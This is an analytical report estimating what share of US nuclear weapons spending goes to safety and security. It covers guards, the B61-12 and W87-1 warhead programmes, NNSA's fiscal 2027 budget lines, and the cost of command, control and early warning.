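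The cost of guards is easier to estimate. In 2021 GAO counted 4,636 funded posts for nuclear security forces at four Air Force bases and 2,269 in the Navy and Marine Corps, mostly at two submarine bases. Assuming each post cost $100,000 a year, they would cost about $690 million a year in total, or between 4 and 5 percent of the $15–16 billion that Hagel cited. This rough estimate leaves out vehicles, helicopters and buildings.

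More spending on safety can also do harm. Inspections would count towards the safety share, but Welch and Harvey believed that the Air Force inspected so much that it increased the risk to the mission. One person's minor mistake could make a whole unit fail an inspection, so commanders protected themselves by adding paperwork and checks, which left experienced technicians less time to train newcomers. Creedon told the Senate that the Air Force also lacked a strong habit of honest self-assessment, which might have revealed problems earlier.

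The evidence for this harm comes mostly from interviews with the people being inspected, who had an obvious reason to complain. Nobody measured whether accidents had become more likely. But Welch had also led the 2008 inquiry that found inspections inadequate, so he was not hostile to them in principle. His two conclusions are compatible, because an expensive inspection programme can still miss the most important work. In 2008 he objected that inspectors sometimes watched a unit prepare only one bomber, and in 2014 that they spent too much time on minor errors and records.

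Some of the changes after 2014 cost very little. Hagel let the Air Force put a four-star general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles, which restored some of the seniority lost since the Cold War. The Air Force also began grading missile officers' exams pass or fail, so officers no longer needed a perfect score to advance.

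## Safety features bought inside new warheads

The government decided against replacing the explosive in the Trident warhead, which would have been a separate project with its own price. Since the 1990s it has bought most new safety and use-control features as part of programmes that rebuild whole weapons. Under a presidential directive, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) should look for ways to improve safety and security in every such programme, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020), an audit of the planned W87-1 warhead. Combining the work makes sense because technicians have to take the old weapon apart anyway, but it hides the cost of safety in a much larger total.

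There are two ways to estimate how much of a new warhead's cost is safety spending. The incremental-cost method takes the price of the chosen design and subtracts the price of a less safe design that would do the same military job. The whole-cost method counts the entire programme as safety spending if safety is the reason for it. The two methods can give very different answers for the same warhead.

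### The B61-12 bomb

In September 2008 the Pentagon and NNSA began studying how to extend the life of the B61, a bomb that American and allied aircraft can carry. Important parts were wearing out, and without new ones the bombs would eventually stop working. Earlier programmes of this kind had done little for safety. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2011) used four of them for comparison, and only one, for the W80-1 cruise missile warhead, planned any safety or security improvements. The government cancelled that programme in 2006.

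The B61 study was much more ambitious. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, asked for options that would replace the bomb's old parts and also improve its safety, security and performance. One option was multipoint safety. Every American weapon already had to be one-point safe, and multipoint safety applies the same limit to accidents that set off the explosive in more than one place. The Drell panel had feared such an accident if a Trident missile's motor blew up beside its warheads. No weapon in the stockpile had multipoint safety, and in September 2010 the study group was still working out its costs and benefits.

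The B61 was also tightly packed, so the group considered moving its contents into a different body to make room for more safety and security features. The group looked at the Mark-84, an ordinary 2,000-pound bomb, and the Joint Standoff Weapon, a guided air-to-surface missile. It rejected both in 2009 because they posed large design risks and did not meet the military's performance requirements. It also gave up on reusing nuclear parts from the W84, a retired cruise missile warhead, partly because there were too few of them.

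The council asked for so much partly for safety, but defence officials told GAO that it also wanted to broaden the design and production work at NNSA's sites and use new ideas from the laboratories. Some of the money spent on studying safety features therefore also kept weapon designers in practice.

According to a GAO follow-up, the agencies eventually recommended Option 3B, the design that became the B61-12, as the most cost-effective one that met military requirements. The design reuses the old plutonium pit and adds safety and security features to the primary, the part of the weapon that contains the pit and the conventional explosive.

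During the study, NNSA's programme manager put the cost at about $4 billion. By July 2024 the estimate was $8.4 billion, compared with an official baseline of $8.0 billion, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024). Other NNSA programmes had contributed another $648 million to develop technology and prepare for manufacturing, for a total of about $9.0 billion. The Air Force supplied the bomb's guided tail separately.

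Some of the growth had little to do with safety. Defense Daily's *B61-12 and W88 Alt-370 Delays Will Cost Up to $850M* reported that replacing unsuitable commercial capacitors would cost $600–700 million for the B61-12 alone. The estimates were also open to question. GAO's *B61-12 Nuclear Bomb* found that NNSA had adopted the programme's own estimate unchanged without documenting why, although another estimate differed.

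None of these totals lists the cost of the safety features separately. Applying the incremental-cost method would require the price of a B61 with the same new parts and military abilities but without the extra safety features. The recommendation of Option 3B shows that officials thought it better value than the alternatives, but it doesn't show the difference in cost.

The whole-cost method is no better here, because safety was not the main reason for spending $8.4 billion. The bomb needed new parts to keep working, and the programme also merged four versions into one and made the bomb more accurate.

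### The W87-1 warhead

The case for the W87-1 depends much more on safety. It will replace the W78, which entered service on the Air Force's Minuteman missiles in 1979 and uses conventional high explosive. The new warhead will use insensitive high explosive and go on Sentinel, the missile due to succeed Minuteman. Sentinel's warhead casing is larger than the W78's, so it has room for the bulkier explosive.

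NNSA began work on a replacement for the W78 warhead in 2010, paused it in 2014 and restarted it in 2019. Early on, it also considered refurbishing the W78. An independent team from NNSA's cost office found in a 2019 review, which GAO cites, that NNSA had dropped this option before comparing costs because a refurbished W78 would not meet military requirements, particularly those for safety. NNSA's rules at the time did not require it to consider cost that early, but they now do.

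GAO describes two levels of safety for the new warhead. The minimum would give it protections that other American weapons already had but the W78 lacked:

- an explosive at least as hard to set off by accident as the insensitive kind
- a fire-resistant pit
- a safety device at the main detonators, which requires a separate signal for each one.

The enhanced level would add features that were new to the stockpile or to ballistic missile warheads. Multipoint safety was again a candidate. Fitting it would be difficult because NNSA would have to show, without a nuclear test, that the changed warhead still worked. The military had not asked for it, but NNSA's own rules required the designers to consider it.

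In December 2018 NNSA estimated that a W87-1 with the minimum features would cost $7.7–13.3 billion and one with the enhanced features $8.6–14.8 billion. The enhanced features therefore added $0.9–1.5 billion. The estimates are for a very early design and exclude the cost of making new pits.

By March 2024, NNSA's estimate for the programme had risen to $15.2–16.3 billion, according to GAO. In 2022, NNSA's cost office had estimated $14.5 billion, or $17.1 billion on more cautious assumptions about risk. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, saw signs in the latest budget papers that NNSA had revised its estimate again.

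NNSA requested $913 million for the W87-1 for fiscal year 2027, up from $649 million the year before. *Weapons Activities*, the Department of Energy budget document containing the request, attributes the increase partly to additional testing and hardware. It lists improved security, safety and use control as the programme's benefits, and schedules the first finished warhead for fiscal year 2033. In 2018 the plan was to have the warhead in service by 2030.

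### From 2 percent to 100 percent

In 2018, Congress asked NNSA for the comparison the agency had skipped. NNSA's response, *W78 Replacement Program (W87-1)* (2018), provides estimates that allow several ways of applying the incremental-cost method. NNSA estimated that a refurbished W78 would cost $8.5–14.2 billion, almost as much as the new warhead. It put the extra cost of developing and making insensitive explosive for the W87-1 at $200–400 million, and the cost of new pits at $300–750 million.

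The table uses the 2018 estimates, in billions of dollars. Each percentage is a low figure divided by the low estimate for the whole programme, or a high figure divided by the high estimate. In the third row, the programme's total also includes the cost of the new pits.

| What counts as the cost of safety | Low | High | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive explosive alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3–2.7% |
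| W87-1 minus a refurbished W78, without new pits | 0.13 | 0.56 | 1.5–3.8% |
| W87-1 minus a refurbished W78, with new pits | 0.43 | 1.31 | 4.8–8.4% |
| Enhanced features alone | 0.9 | 1.5 | about 10% |
| Insensitive explosive and enhanced features | 1.1 | 1.9 | about 13% |
| The whole programme | 8.6 | 14.8 | 100% |

In the second row, the W87-1 has insensitive explosive and many other improvements, yet at the low end it costs only $126 million more than a W78 with none of them. That is less than the cost of the explosive alone. The gap is small because NNSA thought the W78's secondary, the second stage that produces much of a hydrogen bomb's yield, would be much harder to make again than the new warhead's. The saving on the secondary is unrelated to safety, but it offsets most of the cost of the safety features.

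The fifth row is probably the best estimate of what the safety features would cost, but it has errors in both directions. It leaves out the fire-resistant pit and the detonator devices, which have no separate published price. It also assumes that NNSA will include every enhanced feature, though some may prove too difficult.

Insensitive explosive should also save some money later. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles American warheads, workers have to handle conventional explosive in cells designed to collapse and contain an explosion, one weapon per cell. They can work on weapons with insensitive explosive in ordinary bays, which are more numerous and can hold several weapons at once. NNSA thought this could conceivably double the plant's output for such work. The saving would reduce the net cost of the explosive, perhaps to well below $200–400 million, but NNSA gave no dollar value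 for it.

Even the gross figure is far below the Pentagon's 1993 estimate of more than $3 billion for the W88. The two estimates cover different warheads and are not adjusted for inflation, but timing probably explains most of the gap. A new explosive for the W88 meant redesigning a warhead that the Navy had just bought, whereas NNSA was going to spend billions on replacing or refurbishing the W78 anyway.

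The choice of method also changes how much of the annual budget counts as safety spending. If safety spending is spread evenly over the life of the programme, insensitive explosive accounts for $21–25 million of the $913 million requested for 2027. That is less than 0.1 percent of the $27.4 billion request for Weapons Activities. Adding the enhanced features raises the amount to about $117 million, or 0.4 percent. Counting the whole programme as safety spending raises the share to 3.3 percent, about forty times the share for the explosive alone.

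The whole-cost method also makes safety look like poor value. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and insensitive explosive would prevent it. Paying $400 million for the explosive would be worthwhile if the chance of the accident over the warhead's life was at least 4 percent. Paying $14.8 billion for the whole warhead would not be worthwhile on those grounds even if the accident were certain.

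The incremental-cost method is a fairer way to judge the W87-1 if the W78 really needed such an expensive refurbishment. NNSA based its estimate for that work on an earlier programme for the Navy's W76, which remade much of the warhead. Less thorough work can be far cheaper. According to GAO, a programme to modify the W88 will cost $2.9 billion. It replaces the assembly that arms and fires the warhead, adds protection against lightning and renews the conventional explosive, which the Navy still uses.

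If $2.9 billion had been enough to keep the W78 in service, the extra cost of the W87-1 would have been $5.7–11.9 billion, or 66–80 percent of the programme. This comparison is very rough because the W88 is nine years younger than the W78, its modification is not meant to extend its life, and the number of warheads may differ. Much of the extra money would have bought a longer-lasting weapon as well as a safer one. Still, the share of the cost attributed to safety can range from a few percent to more than half, depending on the assumed alternative.

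### Is safety a pretext?

Critics of new warheads suspect that safety features help win support for programmes that would otherwise be hard to defend. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposes much of this spending, questioned whether the safety and security changes in life extension programmes were justified. It noted that Congress had required the head of NNSA to certify that the benefits of the B61 programme outweighed its costs and that no cheaper option would be as effective.

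The history of the W87-1 gives the critics some support. Safety requirements ruled out refurbishing the W78, which seemed cheaper, before anyone had estimated its cost. The Air Force then planned to upgrade its storage buildings to hold only warheads with insensitive explosive, which would have excluded a refurbished W78 as well. By the time Congress asked for a comparison, the agencies had made the old warhead unacceptable in several ways.

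A safer explosive can also lead to much larger purchases. The W78's pit is part of a design that uses conventional explosive, so NNSA chose a different type of pit for the W87-1 and plans to manufacture it from scratch. In 2020 it expected to spend up to $3 billion modernizing its plutonium plant at Los Alamos and about $4.6 billion converting another plant in South Carolina. The W87-1's cost excludes both sums, which total up to about $7.6 billion, compared with at most $400 million for its insensitive explosive.

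NNSA replies that it would need the plants even if the W87-1 reused old pits, because later warheads will require new ones. Whether they will depends partly on how long plutonium lasts. Spaulding (2026) reported in *The U.S. government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that NNSA at first withheld the unclassified summary of a study on ageing plutonium by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. NNSA released the summary in the summer of 2026.

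The agency and its laboratories have a stronger reply on the warhead itself. NNSA's *W87-1 Modification Program (Maintaining the Stockpile)* states that the new warhead will have no new military capabilities but will be safer and more secure than the W78. NNSA's explosives specialists consider insensitive explosive the greatest single improvement that can be made to a weapon's safety. It would also improve security when the Air Force moves warheads between its bases and about 450 scattered launch sites. Staff at the Livermore laboratory, which is designing the W87-1, told GAO that the warhead's primary would work without new nuclear tests because it is based on one the United States had tested several times.

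A congressional source told Air & Space Forces Magazine that since the Cold War the United States had put safety and security first, at the risk of making its weapons less reliable. The source still considered insensitive explosive for this warhead a step in the right direction.

NNSA's claim that refurbishment would save very little is less certain than it sounds, because its two estimates differ by $0.1–0.6 billion while each has a range of about $6 billion. NNSA also made the comparison after choosing the new warhead. GAO judged the W87-1 estimate to be substantially comprehensive, accurate and credible, but only partly well documented.

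If NNSA is roughly right about the W78, safety cannot be a pretext for most of the spending, because the government would have spent most of the money anyway, on a less safe warhead. The critics' case is much stronger if a modest repair would have kept the W78 in service for decades. NNSA put further details of its objections to refurbishment in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot fully check them.

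## The warhead budget for 2027, line by line

The surety work that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) pays for includes building features into new warheads, employing guards, running armoured convoys, managing the codes for locked weapons and inspecting warheads already in service. Its Weapons Activities request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, is for $27,441 million. The request has separate lines for much of this work but none for surety as a whole.

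Most of the money has little to do with safety. The Department of Energy's justification of the request puts $8,786 million, or 32 percent, under Production Modernization, which covers the plants, equipment and materials for making warhead parts. More than half of that is for plutonium pits. Another $3,214 million is for designing and rebuilding warheads. Seven other lines could more plausibly be counted as safety spending. The table adds them one at a time, in millions of dollars.

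| Line added | 2027 request | Running total | Share of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Enterprise Assurance | 121.0 | 121.0 | 0.4% |
| Safety and Environmental Operations | 217.9 | 338.9 | 1.2% |
| Defense Nuclear Security | 1,305.8 | 1,644.7 | 6.0% |
| Secure Transportation Asset | 587.1 | 2,231.8 | 8.1% |
| Information Technology and Cybersecurity | 935.0 | 3,166.8 | 11.5% |
| Stockpile Operations | 1,885.3 | 5,052.1 | 18.4% |
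| Assessment Science | 1,504.3 | 6,556.4 | 23.9% |

### Tampering and plant accidents

Nuclear Enterprise Assurance protects weapons against subversion, meaning secret tampering by a foreign state. An enemy might slip an altered electronic part into a supplier's shipment or plant malicious code in the machines that test finished components. Specialists from all of NNSA's sites look for such weaknesses in each weapon programme and recommend fixes. In 2027 they are due to extend the search to buildings, guard systems and computer networks.

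NNSA fears that tampering could let someone use a weapon without authority, or stop it from working when the president orders its use. The whole line counts as surety spending, even though the second danger resembles a reliability problem, because the department's definition of surety includes protection against sabotage. Congress provided $75.0 million for this small line in 2025, and the 2027 request is 61 percent higher.

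Safety and Environmental Operations is a weaker candidate than its name suggests. Part of it pays for criticality safety, which means preventing plant workers from accidentally bringing together enough plutonium or enriched uranium to start a chain reaction. Other parts cover nuclear safety research, packaging and tracking of nuclear materials, and environmental work. Nearly all of this protects workers and neighbours from the hazards of making weapons, and it does little to stop a finished warhead from exploding in a crash.

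It belongs in the sum if the ratio is meant to show how much a dangerous programme spends on preventing harm of any kind, but not if the ratio is meant to show only how much the United States spends to keep its warheads from going off by accident. Leaving it out cuts the first measure from 1.2 to 0.4 percent. Even 1.2 percent understates the whole effort, because it excludes spending on guards.

### Guards and convoys

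Adding Defense Nuclear Security and the Secure Transportation Asset raises the share to 8.1 percent. These two lines account for 85 percent of the money counted, so most of it pays for protection against thieves and attackers.

Defense Nuclear Security employs more than 2,200 armed officers and protects over 6,000 buildings and about 60,000 people. Even if each officer cost $200,000 a year, their pay would come to about $440 million, a third of the budget line. Much of the rest goes on equipment and systems, including defences against drones and a replacement for Argus, an ageing security system.

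The department's definition of surety covers guards, and a stolen warhead could do at least as much harm as a burning one. But the guards also handle minor incidents at ordinary offices, as they would at any large company. NNSA attributes the higher request partly to growth elsewhere in the weapons complex, such as pit production at Los Alamos and in South Carolina and a larger factory for non-nuclear parts in Kansas City. Some of the extra money will therefore pay to guard more places, not to guard each one better.

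The Secure Transportation Asset moves warheads, weapon parts and nuclear material between sites, using federal agents, armoured tractors, escort vehicles and aircraft. NNSA would have to move these loads even if nobody wanted to steal them, so under the incremental-cost method only the spending above the price of ordinary haulage would count as security. Ordinary haulage, which needs no armed agents, would probably account for little of the total, so it is reasonable to include the whole line.

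A single year's figure for this line can mislead, though. NNSA is requesting 31 percent more for it in 2027, but all of the increase is for operations and equipment, including a replacement aircraft and work on a new armoured trailer, the Mobile Guardian Transporter. The part that covers the agents' and pilots' pay would fall by 4 percent. Buying vehicles can raise the safety share for a few years before it drops again, while the convoys run much as before.

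### Office computers and cybersecurity

Adding Information Technology and Cybersecurity brings the share to 11.5 percent. A spy can copy a warhead design over a network, so defending the networks is as much a part of security as guarding the buildings. The line pays for continuous monitoring and for systems that control who can log in. It also pays for cloud services and general computing for a very large workforce, which NNSA would need even if it had no secrets to protect.

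Counting half of the line as cybersecurity would give a share of 9.8 percent, but half is a guess, and the true proportion might be much lower. The line is also growing by 36 percent, much faster than the guards' budget, so counting all of it would make an office computer upgrade look like a large increase in safety spending.

### Surveillance and the yearly assessment

The last two lines raise the share from 11.5 to 23.9 percent. They fund most of what NNSA calls surveillance, the routine checks on whether old warheads are still in good condition, and much of the science behind the yearly assessment of each warhead type.

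Before 1992 the laboratories could settle a serious doubt about a design by exploding a weapon of that design underground. Now technicians examine weapons returned by the military, test their components, and check how their materials have aged. They also build joint test assemblies, which are versions of a weapon fitted with instruments for flight tests. If something looks wrong, engineers open an investigation to find the cause, work out how many weapons share the fault, and judge whether it affects safety or performance.

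The results go into an annual assessment of each weapon type. Federal law requires the laboratories to consider safety, reliability, performance and effectiveness, and to decide whether the weapon can remain certified without an underground nuclear test. The findings support a report to the president. NNSA sends the Pentagon separate reports on reliability.

Stockpile Operations pays for maintenance, surveillance and much of the assessment work. Its plans for 2027 include both safety work and other work. Engineers will test how the W80-1 cruise missile warhead responds to abnormal heat and analyse the effect of electrostatic discharge on the B83 bomb, both of which are safety questions. They will also build more test hardware for Minuteman flights and replace parts that wear out. These parts include neutron generators, which help to start the nuclear reaction at the right moment, so replacing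 them makes a weapon more likely to work but does not prevent accidents.

Assessment Science has less to do with safety. It pays for the experiments and expertise that let scientists predict how a warhead would behave without exploding one. It supports new safety concepts, but it also helps NNSA certify new weapons. About $261 million of the 2027 request is for construction, mostly at underground laboratories in Nevada. Construction accounts for almost half of the line's 54 percent increase over 2026. Counting the whole line as safety spending would mean treating these building projects as a large improvement in safety.

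Air Force doctrine counts reliability as part of surety, so 23.9 percent is a defensible figure under that definition. The Energy Department's definition leaves out reliability, which excludes most of the spending in these two lines, but not all of it, because surveillance spending supports both safety and reliability.

Each 10 percent of the two lines that an analyst counts as safety adds 1.2 percentage points to the safety share, about as much as Nuclear Enterprise Assurance plus Safety and Environmental Operations.

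### Codes, shipping equipment and research

Some of the clearest surety spending is within Stockpile Operations, including the Code Management System, which handles use-control codes. NNSA plans to develop and deploy a new version that meets National Security Agency requirements.

Another example is the Integrated Surety Architecture, equipment that protects weapons, particularly in transit. In 2027 NNSA plans to make more components of this equipment for the B61 bomb, restart work on a special shipping configuration for the W80-1, and prepare to add the equipment to the Navy's W76 warheads. It will also run a logistics hub to supply the hardware for shipments.

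Both efforts fall largely under Multi-Weapon Systems, a $741.3 million part of Stockpile Operations for work that several weapons share or that NNSA cannot list under a single weapon because of secrecy rules. That sum also covers reliability reports, surveillance equipment and new digital engineering tools. NNSA wants $108 million more for Multi-Weapon Systems than in 2026 and cites the new code system and the shipping equipment among its reasons. Excluding surety work in the budgets for individual weapons, the two efforts could cost at most the full $741.3 million, or 2.7 percent of the account.

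Research on future safety features is even harder to isolate. Weapon Technology and Manufacturing Maturation, a $405.4 million line, develops new technologies, materials and production methods for warheads. Any surety research in it shares that money with work on cutting costs, keeping programmes on schedule and making parts faster. Even counting the entire line as surety research would add only 1.5 percentage points.

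Within these limits, surety as the department defines it probably makes up roughly 7 to 10 percent of the request. Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, the guards and the convoys come to $2,014 million, or 7.3 percent of the account, and adding all of Multi-Weapon Systems raises the share to 10.0 percent. The range leaves out features inside new warheads, which for the W87-1 would add at most about 0.4 percent. It also includes some ordinary guarding and engineering that a stricter count would exclude.

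The estimate is better than either extreme in the table, but it consists overwhelmingly of security spending, including $1,893 million for guards and convoys. Very little of the identifiable money goes to preventing accidental nuclear explosions, which the safety tests and refits address.

### Safety as a reason for new buildings

Other lines also fund some safety. At the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, workers have long processed enriched uranium in Building 9212, which does not meet modern standards for construction, nuclear safety or security. NNSA is building a replacement, the Uranium Processing Facility, at a total cost of $10.35 billion. It expects to finish by January 2032 and wants $290 million for the project in 2027.

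Safety is a reason to replace the old building, but NNSA would need somewhere to make uranium parts anyway. Under the whole-cost method, the 2027 payment would raise the 8.1 percent measure to 9.2 percent. The regular 2026 budget included $730 million for the same project, so the equivalent figure for that year would be 13.4 percent. The drop in safety spending between the two years would come almost entirely from lower construction spending.

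Weapons Activities excludes the salaries and expenses of NNSA's federal staff, who oversee the contractors running the laboratories and plants. NNSA requested another $577 million for these, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Some of those officials work on safety, but counting their salaries in a safety ratio would also require adding the $577 million to the total.

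The agency's separate nonproliferation account includes $686 million for counterterrorism and emergency response, which pays for specialists who prepare for nuclear and radiological threats, including at events such as the 2026 World Cup. They might well respond to an accident with an American warhead, but their work mainly concerns other people's weapons and materials. The $686 million therefore doesn't belong in the sum, and neither does the 9.9 percent that Schwartz and Choubey found for threat reduction.

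### More dollars, smaller share

Spending on the four lines in the 8.1 percent measure would rise about 11 percent between 2026 and 2027, from $2,006 million to $2,232 million. The whole account would grow 35 percent, from $20,378 million to $27,441 million, so the safety share would fall from 9.8 to 8.1 percent. To keep the share at 9.8 percent, NNSA would have had to request about $470 million more for these lines than it did.

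Nearly half of the growth in the account comes from Production Modernization. Pits have the largest single increase, $2,280 million, which is ten times the increase for the four safety lines.

The 9.8 percent for 2026 leaves out $3,885 million that Congress gave Weapons Activities in a 2025 reconciliation law, a budget measure separate from the yearly appropriations. The money was for construction, production equipment, repairs, a warhead for a new sea-launched cruise missile, and several smaller projects. None of it went to the four safety lines. Adding it to the 2026 total lowers the share to 8.3 percent and removes most of the apparent fall between 2026 and 2027.

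The next table shows the same comparison for each measure. Every column uses the money Congress provided, except the last, which uses NNSA's request.

| Lines counted as safety | 2025 | 2026, regular budget | 2026, with reconciliation money | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assurance, plant safety and environment | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Plus guards and convoys | 8.6% | 9.8% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
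| Plus information technology | 11.7% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| Plus Stockpile Operations and Assessment Science | 23.7% | 26.4% | 22.4% | 23.9% |

With the reconciliation money included, the two broadest measures rise from 2026 to 2027 while the two narrower ones fall, so an official could truthfully report either trend. The broad measures rise mainly because of computing and Assessment Science, the two lines that are hardest to justify counting as safety spending. Assessment Science also received $53 million of the reconciliation money, which the table counts in both the safety spending and the total.

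Neither treatment of 2026 is quite right. NNSA can use the reconciliation money until 2029, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the agency planned to commit most of it, but not all, in 2026. Some will pay for work in 2027. For instance, NNSA requested nothing for the sea-launched missile's warhead for 2027 because it still had money left over. Combining 2026 and 2027 avoids most of this problem. The four lines then total $4,238 million out of $51,704 million, or 8.2 percent.

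The 2027 request for Defense Nuclear Security is 71 percent higher than the 2008 figure of $765 million, but its share of the account has fallen from 12 to 4.8 percent because the account has more than quadrupled. The comparison is approximate, since neither increase is adjusted for inflation and NNSA has rearranged its budget since 2008, but no plausible correction would bring the share back to 12 percent.

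The safety share can fall without the weapons becoming less secure. NNSA requested $1,947 million to build the pit plant in South Carolina, and a plant that has not yet received plutonium needs fewer guards than one in operation. Cancelling the project would raise the safety share from 8.1 to 8.8 percent without making any existing weapon safer. But the plant will eventually need a full guard force, so a low share during construction may mean that some of the safety spending is still to come.

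NNSA's projections do not show the cost of guarding new plants. The share stays at 8.1 or 8.2 percent every year through 2031. But projected funding for Defense Nuclear Security also rises by exactly 2 percent each year, which looks more like a standard allowance for inflation than a plan for guarding those plants.

### The budget Congress has yet to pass

Congress has not yet enacted a full-year warhead budget for 2027, and the final amount may be much smaller than the request. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give NNSA $27.07 billion in total, $5.73 billion less than the agency requested. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Summary FY27* puts the Weapons Activities part at $22.1 billion. The four safety lines would make up 10.1 percent of that part if they received everything NNSA requested, or 9.1 percent if they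 stayed at their 2026 level. Both shares are higher than the 8.1 percent in the request because nearly all of the cut would fall on other work.

Two defence bills have come much closer to NNSA's figure. The House bill would authorize $27.59 billion for Weapons Activities and the Senate bill $27.02 billion. Authorization lets a programme go ahead, but appropriations bills provide the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its energy and water bill, which covers NNSA, on 12 November.

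NNSA is meanwhile working under a stopgap law that extended current spending through 11 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*). Another stopgap would by default hold most spending at existing levels and exclude new programmes (Rosenberg, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee announced such a bill on 8 December (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). It would provide full-year money for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for nuclear weapons.

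A long delay would not be unusual. President Trump signed the 2026 energy and water act on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. While a stopgap holds every line at its 2026 level, the safety share of the regular budget stays at 9.8 percent. It will fall to the 8.1 percent in NNSA's April 2026 proposal only if Congress funds the new factories as well as the guards.

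## Command, control and early warning

The Defense Department, not the warhead budget, pays for the systems through which a president would learn of an attack or order a nuclear strike. They cost several times as much as the guards and convoys in the warhead budget. These systems are usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, a term that often also covers early-warning satellites and radars. They are the hardest part of nuclear spending to classify, because the radars and radios that would help a president retaliate also help prevent an unauthorized strike or one based on a mistake.

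### Two purposes for the same equipment

The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2014 to 2023* (2013) lists the main command, control, communications and early-warning systems. Command and control includes the headquarters that direct nuclear forces, the Pentagon's command centre, and aircraft that serve as flying command posts. Communications includes satellites and radio networks meant to keep working in a nuclear war. Early warning includes satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, radars that track missiles in flight, and sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Each part serves both sides of the always/never rule, which requires that nuclear weapons always work when properly ordered and never detonate otherwise.

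| Part | Carrying out an ordered strike | Preventing an unordered or mistaken one |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Lets leaders give orders even after an attack | Keeps the decision with the president and senior commanders |
| Communications | Carries the order to the crews | Lets headquarters hold back unlocking codes and call off alerts |
| Early warning | Gives leaders time to act before missiles land | Shows that no attack is under way |

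The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these aims the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. He distinguished two ways of running an arsenal. Under delegative control, officers in the field can fire their weapons without further help from the capital, so an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by destroying the government. Under assertive control, leaders keep that ability for themselves, for instance with coded locks. This protects against a rogue officer, but a broken radio link could leave the weapons useless.

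Spending on NC3 can make the dilemma less severe. If a radio network can survive an attack, much of General Lemnitzer's objection to coded locks no longer applies, because leaders can keep tight control and still expect their orders to get through. A flying command post can also help, because a president who can still give orders after an attack is under less pressure to launch on the first warning. The Air Force is converting Boeing 747s into new command posts in a $13 billion programme, according to The Cipher Brief. There is no obvious way to divide that sum between retaliation and restraint.

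### About a fifth of the nuclear budget

NC3 accounts for $14.1 billion of the $65.9 billion that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated for nuclear forces in 2025, or 21 percent. Its share over the ten years from 2025 to 2034 is 19 percent, the same as the ten-year share in CBO's 2013 estimate. The table compares these figures with those in CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2026* (2017) and CBO (2023), in billions of dollars. Rounding affects some of the sums.

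| Period | Command and control | Communications | Early warning | All NC3 | All nuclear forces | NC3 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2023 | 13 | 23 | 20 | 56 | 296 | 18.9% |
| 2017–2026 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 58 | 344 | 16.9% |
| 2023–2032 | 24 | 34 | 58 | 117 | 660 | 17.7% |
| 2025–2034 | 35 | 41 | 78 | 154 | 817 | 18.8% |
| 2025 alone | 3.4 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 14.1 | 65.9 | 21.4% |

Two other estimates also give a share of about 17 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported $52 billion for NC3 out of about $299 billion in the 2015 edition, and the Arms Control Association (2021) reported $94 billion out of about $551 billion in the 2021 edition.

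Between the first estimate and the latest, NC3 spending and total nuclear spending both nearly tripled, before adjusting for inflation. NC3's share stayed steady more likely because submarines, missiles, bombers and command systems all aged together and are being replaced at the same time than because the government has a rule for how much to spend on control. About half of the $154 billion, $79 billion, is for modernizing NC3.

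The mix of spending also changed considerably within the steady total. Early warning grew from 36 to 51 percent of NC3 spending, while communications fell from 41 to 27 percent. Counting only communications as safety would therefore show the safety share of all nuclear spending falling from 7.8 to 5.0 percent, while counting only early warning would show it rising from 6.8 to 9.5 percent.

The NC3 share also depends on what the total includes. CBO counts only a quarter of the cost of B-52 and B-21 bombers as nuclear, because they also carry conventional weapons. Counting the full cost would add $84 billion to the latest ten-year total and lower the NC3 share from 18.8 to 17.1 percent. CBO also estimates that nuclear programmes will run $129 billion over budget, but it does not split that sum between NC3 and other programmes. Dividing the $154 billion for NC3 by the $946 billion total that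 includes these overruns gives 16.3 percent, which is too low because the NC3 figure excludes any overruns.

No comparable share is public yet for 2027. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told senators that its request included $71 billion for nuclear delivery systems and NC3 together, according to the War Department.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

A series of false alarms shows how hard it is to separate the two purposes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes how the warning system worked at the time. Satellites looked for the heat of a launch, and radars then looked for the missiles themselves. Something that fooled one kind of sensor was unlikely to fool the other. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, processed the data and sent the results to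 three other command posts, including that of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles.

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into NORAD's live computers and appeared as a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Radars and satellites had detected no launches, so officers soon recognised the alarm as false. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander reported in a letter, since published by the National Security Archive, that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

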